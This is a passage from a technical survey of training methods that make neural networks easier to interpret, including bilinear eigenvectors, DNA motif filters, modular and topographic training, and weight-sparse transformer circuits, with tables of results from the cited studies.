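Shifting or blurring the training images made the eigenvectors smoother, but the spots at the edge only turned into smooth patches. Dropout had little effect. Weight decay changed the top eigenvectors little but shrank many of the small eigenvalues, which leaves fewer pictures to inspect. According to the paper's main text, adding more noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in an appendix show an increase.

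Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They trained a bilinear network to output "true" when an image resembled one particular handwritten 1, or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. One eigenvalue was large, the rest were close to zero, and the large one's eigenvector showed the target digit. This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule from weights alone, although the rule suited the method unusually well, because a squared match is large for both a pattern and its opposite, which is nearly what the rule requires.

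A harder test was to use the pictures to fool the network. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so an image of one would also activate others. Pearce and colleagues therefore calculated a mask that activates one eigenvector for the digit 3 but not the other nine in a set of ten. In two dimensions, if the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the mask for the first is (1, −1.33), which resembles neither. The mask for 3 didn't look like a 3, but adding it to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a shuffled copy did, and the network often classified the altered images as 3s. The digit-like eigenvector is therefore a correct part of the calculation, but it gives a poor idea of the range of inputs that the network will classify as a 3.

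They then made a mask for the network trained without noise, using only edge pixels that had ink in fewer than 1% of images. This mask also worked, which showed that the ugly spots at the edge reflected a real weakness that anyone could exploit by hand.

Using bilinear layers in language models raises the loss only slightly. A small transformer with them reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a popular alternative, trained on the same data, and 1.336 for SwiGLU given the same training time. But the method requires choosing which outputs to explain, and while a digit network has ten obvious ones, deeper models do not. For those, Pearce and colleagues take the outputs from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a set of example texts, so the analysis no longer rests on the weights alone. They also warn that one eigenvector may combine several unrelated patterns, partly because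 eigenvectors must be at right angles to one another.

### DNA filters and known motifs

Biology has a larger set of known patterns to compare filters with. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short stretches of DNA, and each binds most strongly to a characteristic sequence, called its motif. DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T, so a network can receive a sequence as a grid with four rows and one column per position. A first-layer filter that covers 19 positions has 76 weights. Researchers usually draw the filter as a logo, a row of letters whose heights show how strongly it responds to them, and look for a similar motif in a database.

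Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, tested whether such matches are meaningful. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from those of 12 transcription factors. The network's task was to identify which motifs were present. Because Koo and Eddy had planted the motifs, they knew what a good filter should look like.

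Researchers varied the size of the pooling window, within which the network keeps only a filter's largest activation. With small windows, one filter can detect the CAC in the motif CACGTG, another can detect the GTG, and the next layer can check that the two are side by side. A large window discards their exact positions, so the next layer can't distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC, and the first-layer filters have to learn whole motifs.

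The table gives the results for networks with 30 first-layer filters. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a sequence with a given motif than to one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Pooling window | AUC | Filters matching any motif in the database | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
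| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The network with a window of 1 does the task as well as the one with a window of 25, but almost none of its first-layer filters match a planted motif, while almost all of the other network's do. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the filters are readable. The network with a window of 1 learned the motifs in its second layer, where about 85% of the filters match a planted one. When Koo and Eddy used a large window and also shortened the filters to three letters, so that neither layer could capture a whole motif, the AUC fell to 0.648.

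The two columns of matches show that comparing filters with a database can mislead. In the network without pooling, about seven of the 30 filters resemble some known motif, but hardly any of those motifs were in the data. A biologist working with real DNA, where the true motifs aren't known in advance, could easily publish all seven as discoveries. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* reports filters that match the motifs of well-known factors such as CTCF and SOX9. Those matches are plausible, but resemblance alone isn't enough to show that a network uses the motif.

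Even when filters correctly matched known motifs, the number of filters per motif varied, although all the motifs were equally common. Koo and Eddy attribute this to how easily training finds each motif from a random start, so several copies of a motif don't show that it is important. They also built each logo from the test sequences that activated the filter most strongly, so the logo summarises the filter's behaviour on those sequences and doesn't show its weights directly.

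On real DNA, making the filters more readable slightly lowered the AUC, from 0.918 without pooling to 0.903 with a window of 25, while the share of filters matching a relevant motif rose from 2.0% to 74.7%. Real sequences contain many more patterns than the artificial ones, and 30 whole-motif filters can't cover them all. With 120 filters and the same window, the AUC rose to 0.920.

Changing the activation function has a similar effect. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) replaced ReLU in the first layer with the exponential function. If a whole motif gives a filter a total of 6 and half a motif gives 3, the ratio between the activations is 2 to 1 with ReLU but about 20 to 1 with the exponential. Fragments then contribute little, which probably encourages filters to learn whole motifs. According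 to *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, the exponential works even in a deep network that otherwise spreads its motifs over several filters. *ExplaiNN*, a network design in which each component has a single filter, uses the exponential for this reason.

*Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2022) requires every filter to be a set of probabilities, so that the four weights at each position are non-negative and add up to 1. Biologists already describe motifs in this form, so they can compare a filter with a known motif without converting it first. Park and colleagues report that their filters reproduce known motifs while the network models the data accurately. However, any filter trained under this constraint will look like some kind of motif, so its format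 alone is little evidence that it has learned a real one.

### Filters made of zeros and ones

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes a network whose filters are checklists. The network detects "gaming the system", which means getting through exercises by guessing or extracting answers from the hints. The data come from 59 students who used an algebra tutoring program for a school year. Each example is a sequence of five actions, described by yes-or-no features such as "asked for help" or "entered a similar answer". An expert had labelled about 7% of the original sequences as gaming.

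Each filter covers three consecutive actions. A penalty pushes its weights towards 0 or 1:

penalty = Σ |w² − w|

This penalty is zero when a weight is exactly 0 or 1, and between those values it peaks at ½. Three more penalties discourage filters with too many ones, filters that give one action two submission types (such as a help request and a wrong answer), and combinations of features that can never occur together.

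The rest of the network has no learned weights in its final form. A filter matches if every feature marked 1 is present, and features marked 0 may take any value. If at least one filter matches, the network classifies the behavior as gaming. An explanation such as "this student asked for help, then guessed, then repeated the answer" is therefore faithful by construction, because it is the complete reason for the decision.

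The constraints made training difficult. After a while the gradients vanished and the filters stopped improving, so Pinto and Paquette restarted the process 50 times, resetting the weak filters each time. This produced 102,400 filters, but only 210 remained after they removed the imprecise, duplicate and redundant ones, and the final network uses 132.

Since gaming is rare, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 94% of the time. Pinto and Paquette therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond what chance would produce. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. All the scores below are for new data:

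| Model | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 |
| Constrained network, 132 learned patterns | 0.319 |
| 13 patterns written with an expert's help | 0.330 |
| Earlier ensemble using features based on the expert's reasoning | 0.376 |

The network does nearly as well as the handwritten patterns and clearly worse than the ensemble. Pinto and Paquette did not report results for the same network without its constraints, so the table doesn't show how much the constraints hurt performance. Only about a third of the sequences the network flagged were actually gaming. For the rest, an explanation would be right about why the network flagged the student but wrong about what the student was doing.

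The learned patterns have the same format as the expert's, but none matches an expert pattern exactly, and only three pairs are close. Despite the penalty on large numbers of ones, a learned filter has 12 on average, compared with about five in an expert pattern. To understand the whole network, a teacher would therefore have to study 132 checklists of about 12 conditions each. Pinto and Paquette cite a previous comparison in which the expert's short patterns were easier to interpret than the earlier machine-learning model and the ensemble.

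They have not yet tested whether people can read the learned filters, but they plan two experiments. In one, people will use an explanation to predict the network's answer for a new sequence. In the other, they will say what would have to change in a sequence to reverse the answer. Someone who merely finds an explanation convincing would do badly at both. Baek et al. and Pearce et al. report no such tests either, and rely on their own inspection to call their pictures interpretable.

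## Penalising long connections and arranging units in space

A smoothness penalty can act on a picture of digit weights because pixels have neighbours, whereas the order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes neither the function the network computes nor its L1 and L2 penalties. Training therefore does nothing to put related units side by side, and a connection graph can look tangled even when the task divides neatly into parts. To make position meaningful, some researchers penalise long connections, and others push neighbouring units towards similar weights.

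### Brain-inspired modular training

In a brain, a long nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) similarly penalised long connections in artificial networks, and called the method brain-inspired modular training. They hoped it would produce modules, groups of units with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. According to *Beyond topography*, Jacobs and Jordan had already penalised weights in proportion to their length in small networks in 1992. Liu and colleagues added a way of rearranging the units during training.

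The method starts by placing every unit in a plane. The units of a layer stand in a row between x = 0 and x = A, and each row lies a distance y above the previous one. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance it covers plus the vertical one:

length = |x − x′| + y

Training then minimises:

total loss = data loss + λ × (Σ length × |weight| + y × Σ |bias|)

If A = 0, all connections are equally long and this is an ordinary L1 penalty. In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1, so a connection running the full width of the plane was penalised about 20 times as heavily as a vertical one with the same weight. To keep a weight from ending at zero, the gradient of the data loss must exceed λ × length in size, instead of λ, so a long connection remains only if it is very useful for fitting the data.

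Gradient descent can resize connections but can't move units, which is why the method also needs swaps. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, one of each at x = 0 and one at x = 1, in rows 0.5 apart. The left hidden unit reads the right input with a weight of 2 and feeds the right output with a weight of 1. The right hidden unit does the same for the left input and output. All four connections cross the plane, so each has a length of 1.5, and the cost is:

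(2 + 1 + 2 + 1) × 1.5 = 9

If the hidden units trade places and keep their connections, all four connections become vertical, each with a length of 0.5. The penalty falls to 3 and the outputs stay the same. Gradient descent would have difficulty reaching this arrangement in small steps, because it would have to weaken working connections before their replacements worked.

Trying every order would take far too long, so every 200 training steps the program ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and picks the top few (6 for the formulas, 30 for most other tasks). For each of these, it makes the swap within the layer that lowers the penalty most. Inputs and outputs can move too, so their order in the finished drawing usually also results from training. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) lets training move the units directly.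 It divides every distance by the average distance, so shrinking the whole layout doesn't weaken the penalty.

The penalty strength, λ, changes during training. For the formulas, it is 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. Presumably the strong middle phase removes connections and the weak last phase lets the remaining weights recover from the shrinking.

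### What the graphs reveal

The structure of the formulas was known, so the graphs could be checked against it. In one test, the first output was x₂² + sin(πx₄) and the second was (x₁ + x₃)³. The trained network split into two halves, one for each output, with no visible connection between them. This is strong evidence, because if no path leads from x₁ to the first output, changing x₁ can't affect that output, whatever the units in between are doing. But Liu and colleagues draw each weight with a thickness relative to the largest in its layer, so some connections that seem to be missing are only too thin to see. To check whether these connections matter, one can set the small weights to zero and measure the loss. The paper's preprint includes such a test on a similar problem, where Liu and colleagues could prune their network further than one trained with plain L1 at the same loss.

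Another formula was √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two points. One hidden layer ended up with a single active unit, whose activation closely followed the sum under the root. All the information about the four inputs passes through this unit, so the network must reduce them to one number before computing the output.

With so few weights left, the researchers could even write down how the network squares a number:

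x² ≈ 1.84σ(1.53x) − 1.33x

Here σ(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the activation function. The expression gives about 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, but the correct value is 1 in both cases. A reader of the graph would learn that this part of the network approximates a square, but not that it gives different values for x and −x.

Liu and colleagues ran ablations on two of the other tasks. One network separated two interlocking crescents of points with only six useful hidden units, and setting any one of its surviving weights to zero made it misclassify some points. The other network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 59. Its graph had three separate branches, and removing one cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. The researchers compare the branches to voters in a majority vote. The comparison is doubtful, because if each of three voters knew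 the answer, removing one would leave two who still got it right. The branches more likely hold partial information that the network has to combine.

In another task, the network learned to combine the 24 possible orderings, or permutations, of four objects, and only nine of the units that encode a permutation stayed active. Mathematicians can represent these permutations by 3 × 3 matrices, which also have nine entries, but the units are not simply those entries in another form. In an appendix to the preprint, Liu and colleagues searched for a linear transformation that would turn the matrices into the learned activations. In each of 100 attempts, the best one left 56% of the activations' squared size unexplained. The main text nevertheless treats the match as exact. One of the nine units does have a simple meaning, since it is positive for even permutations and negative for odd ones.

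For handwritten digits, the researchers placed the units in three-dimensional space to keep the pixels in their two-dimensional grid. The network dropped the border pixels that are always black and put the outputs for 1 and 7 side by side. Most weights in the middle layer looked negative, which the researchers took as a sign that the network checks for patterns a digit lacks. They did not remove any units to test this.

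They also trained a small transformer to work out an unknown multiplier w from one example and apply it to a new number. The residual stream links all the layers, so every layer had to use the same order of units. The researchers left out the usual step that rescales each vector. The graph makes it easy to see which units are active, but pairs of units, rather than single units, encode w in a nonlinear way that nobody could have read from the lines between them.

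The exact layout also depends on chance. In the remainder task, random changes of about one millionth to the starting weights noticeably altered the wiring near the output, although the modules mostly stayed in place.

### What a modularity score measures

To put a number on what the eye sees in these graphs, Liu and colleagues used Newman's modularity, or Q:

Q = share of connections inside groups − share expected by chance

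The expected share is what random rewiring would give if each unit kept its number of connections. With two equal groups and 90% of the connections inside them, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For g equal groups, Q can be at most 1 − 1/g.

The table gives averages over five training runs. The first three rows and the transformer row report mean squared error, and the others report accuracy.

| Task | Result: no penalty | Result: L1 | Result: modular training | Q: no penalty | Q: L1 | Q: modular training |
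|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Formulas with shared parts | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Distance formula | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two crescents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Remainders | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Orderings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
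| Transformer | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Modular training has the highest Q on every task. But plain L1, which ignores position, more than doubles Q on five of the eight tasks, so a large part of the gain comes from having fewer connections. The distance penalty and swapping add more than L1 does for the digits and the transformer.

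The classifiers lose almost no accuracy. The error on the distance formula is about eleven times as large, but the typical error is still small, rising from about 0.01 to 0.04 on outputs of up to 2.8. An earlier paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), also trained fully connected networks to form groups with little loss of accuracy. It found that trained networks are often more clustered than random ones even when training doesn't encourage clustering.

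Q does not measure what the units compute, so a high score does not mean that each group has its own function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network to test how closely Q and functional specialisation are related. Each of its two 100-unit subnetworks receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The subnetworks therefore only need to exchange whether their digits are odd or even, and each could specialise in its own digit.

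The researchers varied the number of connections between the subnetworks and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output stage to test which digit each subnetwork could identify, searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised a given digit, and checked whether a subnetwork's activity stayed similar when only the other digit changed. With two subnetworks, Q can't exceed 0.5. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between them exist, there was little or no specialisation. Two of the measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49 and fewer than 1% of those connections remained.

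These thresholds don't apply directly to the table, because Liu and colleagues' networks can have more than two groups, and those groups formed during training. But the thresholds show that a moderately high Q doesn't prove that the groups do different things.

### Twenty tasks on one grid

A network that learns many tasks gives modules a chance to specialise. In the follow-up study, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, trained a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activations back into itself at every time step. The 20 tasks were modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys and shared some of their steps. The 400 hidden units lay on a 20 × 20 grid. The loss combined plain L1 with the length penalty:

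total loss = data loss + λ × (Σ |weight| + A × Σ length × |weight|)

The first sum also includes the biases, and the second covers only the connections among hidden units. The program swapped units as before.

About 100 units remained important after training. The researchers grouped them by how much each unit's activity varied during each task, without using their positions, and coloured the grid by group. The colours formed patches. To check whether chance could explain the patches, they counted the units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, measured how spread out each group was, and compared both results with 10,000 random rearrangements of the same units. Only the network trained with the length penalty and swaps was clearly more clustered than chance, while networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty looked like random arrangements.

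On the 20 tasks, modular training also gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than L1. When the researchers arranged the units in a line, or used a harder set of 84 tasks, the trade-off was about the same as with L1, but the clusters still appeared.

This is better evidence than Q because it connects position with activity. Activity can still mislead, since a unit that just copies an input will vary during a task even if the answer doesn't depend on that unit. Many fairly strong connections also ran between distant parts of the grid, probably from one cluster to another, so the clusters may not work independently. *Growing Brains* reports no ablation. Removing one patch at a time and measuring accuracy on all 20 tasks would test whether only the tasks that share a particular step lose accuracy.

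### Neighbours with similar weights

In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, such as faces or edges at similar angles. Several groups have tried to reproduce this arrangement by laying out a network's units on a flat sheet and penalising differences between the weights of adjacent units. This penalty does not depend on the length of the connections.

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, call their version the all-topographic neural network, or All-TNN. Each unit sees a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. The smoothness penalty compares each unit with its neighbours to the right and below:

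penalty = average of ½ × (distance to right neighbour + distance to lower neighbour)

The researchers sum this average over the layers and multiply the total by a strength α. "Distance" means cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two sets of weights. It is 0 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), which differ only in scale, and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The edges of the sheet wrap around, so the penalty doesn't favour the centre.

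After training on 1.5 million photographs, the first layer had smooth maps of preferred edge angle, including points where all the angles meet, as in the primate cortex. The last layer had clusters of units that preferred faces, places or tools. The same network without the penalty had no smooth maps, so the photographs alone don't produce them. Larger values of α gave larger clusters.

The smoothness penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. The network classified 36.9% of images correctly into 565 categories without the penalty, and 34.5%, 36.0% and 35.8% with α set to 1, 10 and 100. A comparable convolutional network reached 43.2%, so giving up shared filters reduced accuracy far more than smoothing did.

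Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, use a penalty that also works for convolutional networks and transformers. In a layer arranged on a sheet, the weights from any one input to all the units form an image. The penalty compares each of these images, Cᵢ, with a blurred copy, C′ᵢ:

penalty = −(1/N) × Σ cosine similarity of Cᵢ and C′ᵢ

N is the number of images, and the factor τ sets the strength of the penalty. The blur shrinks the image by a factor of three in each direction, then enlarges it again. In one dimension, suppose the blur replaces three weights with their average. Then (1, 1, 1) stays the same, so its similarity to its blurred copy is 1. The isolated weight in (1, 0, 0) spreads out to give (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the similarity is only 0.58.

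In an image classifier trained this way, the regions for faces and bodies largely coincided, while those for scenes lay elsewhere, as in the human brain. At the highest strength, τ = 50, accuracy dropped by 25% from the unpenalised ResNet-18. In a version built to compare with an earlier model, TDANN, accuracy dropped by 3%, against 6% for TDANN, though the two had different training objectives. A small language model with the penalty did about as well on a grammar test as one without it. Its units clustered by how far back in the text words still affected their activity. One cluster had short windows, another had long ones, and a third fitted neither description.

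Other models are trained with a spatial term that encourages neighbouring units to be active together. *TopoLM* (2024), a language model, ended with a validation loss of 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the spatial term. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) puts units for vision, sound and language on one sheet. Lu and colleagues compared weights instead, because units can be active together without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for cars and one for roads would often respond to the same photographs.

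*Topoformer* (2025), which arranges the units of a transformer spatially, reports that the main dimensions of its maps were not easily interpreted.

### Removing clusters and regions

A penalty on differences will group similar units together whatever the network does with them, so the clusters of face units in these maps can look as if they serve a function even if they don't. A unit that responds to faces may not be needed to recognise a face.

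Lu and colleagues did remove parts of their sheets. They first mapped how varied the preferred edge angles were at each place. In the smoothed networks, variety was high in the centre of the sheet, where the photographs usually show their subject, and low towards the edges. When the researchers shifted all the training images down and to the right, the varied region moved with them. They then removed a quarter of the units, from either the most varied or the most uniform regions:

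| Penalty strength α | Accuracy, intact | Varied regions removed | Uniform regions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |

The map correctly predicts which regions the network can more easily do without, but only when the penalty is used. The visible pattern is then a faithful guide to redundancy, but this doesn't show what each region does. To find out whether the face cluster recognises faces, one would have to remove it and check whether the network still recognised tools and places. Lu and colleagues suggest removing the face units in future work. Deb and colleagues also removed weights and found that their networks tolerated it better than ordinary ones, but they removed the smallest weights rather than those of a particular cluster.

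In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) used activation patching, a relative of ablation that copies a unit's activation from one input into the network while it processes another. Nainani compared digit classifiers trained with no penalty, with plain L1, with the length penalty or swaps added separately, and with the full method. To find a circuit that detects closed loops, Nainani copied activations from an 8 into a run on a 3, or from a 6 into a run on a 5. Nainani reports that the full method gave better and sparser circuits and made them faster to find. However, an 8 also has more ink on the left than a 3, so a unit that responds to this ink would pass the test without detecting loops. The search also picks units one by one and doesn't test whether they belong to the same visible module.

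Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained an image transformer with a penalty on the sum of squared differences between neighbouring units' weights. They call this penalty TopoLoss, a name Deb and colleagues use for a different formula. For each class, they took the 16 units most active on its images, patched all 16 into a run on another image and measured how much the class scores changed. Without the penalty, the change was 1.68 times as large as for 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

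The sets that the paper calls spatial clusters were barely clustered. The average distance between two units in a set was 10.6 grid steps without the penalty, the same as for a random set, and 9.9 with it. The units were scattered over most of the 16 × 24 sheet, so the experiment did not test a group that anyone could pick out by eye. The penalty also did not make single units easier to label. Their average selectivity, on a scale where 1 means responding to only one class, was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it.

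## Language models trained with few connections

The graphs from modular training are easy to follow largely because they have few lines, and plain L1, which ignores length, already removes most of the others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) takes sparsity much further in language models. In its sparsest transformers, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The units have no positions, so connection length is not a factor.

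### Keeping most weights at zero

The models have roughly the design of GPT-2 and predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero, instead of adding a sparsity penalty to the loss. With a limit of one in a thousand, 1,000 weights remain nonzero in a matrix of a million.

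Unlike an L1 penalty, the cut-off doesn't shrink the weights it keeps, and it lets the researcher choose the number of connections instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights, but on a toy language task it gave a slightly higher loss than the cut-off at every level of sparsity.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. The program still calculates a gradient for every weight, and if one update makes a zeroed weight large enough to rank among those being kept, its new value is kept too. Training starts with all the weights in use and steadily reduces the number allowed to be nonzero over the first half of the run, which lowers the final loss substantially.

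The limit covers biases and the table that turns each token into its starting vector. The program leaves each hidden unit at least four weights where possible, so that fewer units become permanently inactive. It also zeroes about three quarters of the activations at most points in the network. The only exempt component is a full, directly readable table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

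Limiting a model to few nonzero weights should make it more readable because it makes it harder to spread a concept across many numbers. In an ordinary transformer, a concept can occupy hundreds of numbers in the residual stream, and a unit needs hundreds of weights to read it. A unit with only a few weights can read the concept better if it is stored in one number, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel. Leo Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that exact zeros are a straightforward way to ensure there are no interference weights, the useless or harmful connections that arise when features share dimensions.

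### Pruning a model down to one task

Even so, the models in the main comparison have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, too many to read. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the part of the model that each task needs. In one task the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and follow the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

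Their circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, one channel of an attention head, or one residual channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. A circuit in which one hidden unit reads one residual channel and writes to another has three nodes and two edges. These parts are much smaller than those in some earlier circuit work, which treated a whole attention head as one part.

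To find a circuit, a program gives every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. Nodes with a positive number stay active. The program freezes the others at their average activation over the training text, which is mean ablation. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise:

task loss + k × number of active nodes

Here k sets the penalty for each node. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful slope, so the program calculates gradients using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Finally, it searches for the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

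The model's weights stay fixed, but the program rescales and shifts the pruned model's final scores. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

### How one model closes a string

Python accepts print("hello") and print('hello'), but the two quotation marks must match. In the training text's tokens, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, as do the closing pair. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this choice with 12 nodes and 9 edges, and their drawing shows all of them:

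| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual channel 205 | Hidden unit 2790 | Detects an opening single quote |
| Residual channel 207 | Hidden unit 863 | Detects an opening double quote |
| Hidden unit 2790 | Residual channel 985 | Marks the token as a quote |
| Hidden unit 863 | Residual channel 985 | Marks the token as a quote |
| Hidden unit 2790 | Residual channel 460 | Makes the channel negative for a single quote |
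| Hidden unit 863 | Residual channel 460 | Makes the channel positive for a double quote |
| Residual channel 985 | Key channel of head 82 | Lets later tokens find the quote |
| Residual channel 460 | Value channel of head 82 | Supplies the type of quote |
| Value channel of head 82 | Residual channel 83 | Writes the type at the current token |

The first six edges belong to the first MLP layer, which works on the opening token. Suppose all the weights are 1 or −1, and let D be 1 for a double quote and S be 1 for a single one. The two channels that the layer writes to are then:

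channel 985 = D + S

channel 460 = D − S

Channel 985 is 1 for either kind of quote, and channel 460 is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one.

The last three edges belong to an attention head in layer 10. An attention head gives each token a query and a key. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key, then uses an exponential function to turn the scores into proportions, which determine how much each token counts. In this circuit the query is a positive constant, so the proportions depend only on the keys, which come from channel 985. If the opening quote scores 6 and ten other tokens score 0, the quote receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 98% of the total. The head therefore copies almost only the quote's value, +1 or −1, into channel 83, whose sign determines which closing token gets the higher score.

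The twelfth node is the query, which has no incoming edge because it is constant. Channels 460 and 985 each count as two nodes, one where a layer writes to the channel and one where another layer reads it. To check that treating the query as constant is a fair simplification, the researchers held it constant across all the training text in the full model. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the rise from setting the query to zero.

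Channel 83 also has the same meaning outside the task. In ordinary Python code, the head's contribution to it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though the researchers chose this example because it is unusually clean. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to the two hidden units and the head's two channels. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, but 41 edges are few enough for a person to inspect individually.

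### Counting brackets

A second circuit helps the model close a flat list with one square bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head activates only if the average is high enough to suggest a nested list.

Different numbers of brackets can produce the same average: two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, and so does one among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They also predicted that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list twice, and it did. The mistake on long lists appeared in the unpruned model and even in dense models of similar ability. Someone with a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict such specific errors, so these results are stronger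 evidence of faithfulness than the ablations.

The drawing is less complete than the one for strings. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges, and the researchers left out other nodes with another 1,217 edges. They also removed some duplicated parts by hand and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They could explain a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, only in outline. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had picked them because they looked simple.

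### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with matching pretraining loss, the loss on ordinary code. They pruned both for each task and averaged the number of edges. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit made the task loss much worse, so by this test the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

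When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but worsens the pretraining loss. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and a better loss. If the matrices grow while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, there are more possible positions for those weights, and each unit has fewer of them on average. Training on more text also lowers the pretraining loss, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

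The number of edges in a circuit is only a proxy for readability. Gao and colleagues tried another measure, which replaces each node's activation with one of two values, roughly "on" and "off", and measures how much the task loss rises. If it rises little, the nodes are easier to explain, because an explanation only has to cover when they are on, not how strongly they respond. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this measure, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

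Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a common chip for AI, the hardware for such blocks performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Nonzero weights scattered at random are hard to pack into blocks. The training method also requires extra computation because it starts from a dense model and calculates gradients for weights that are zero.

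Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both that limit and the compute needed for training as unsolved problems.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models might help explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one of two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with what they call bridges. A bridge is a pair of learned maps between the two models' activations at some layer, one in each direction.

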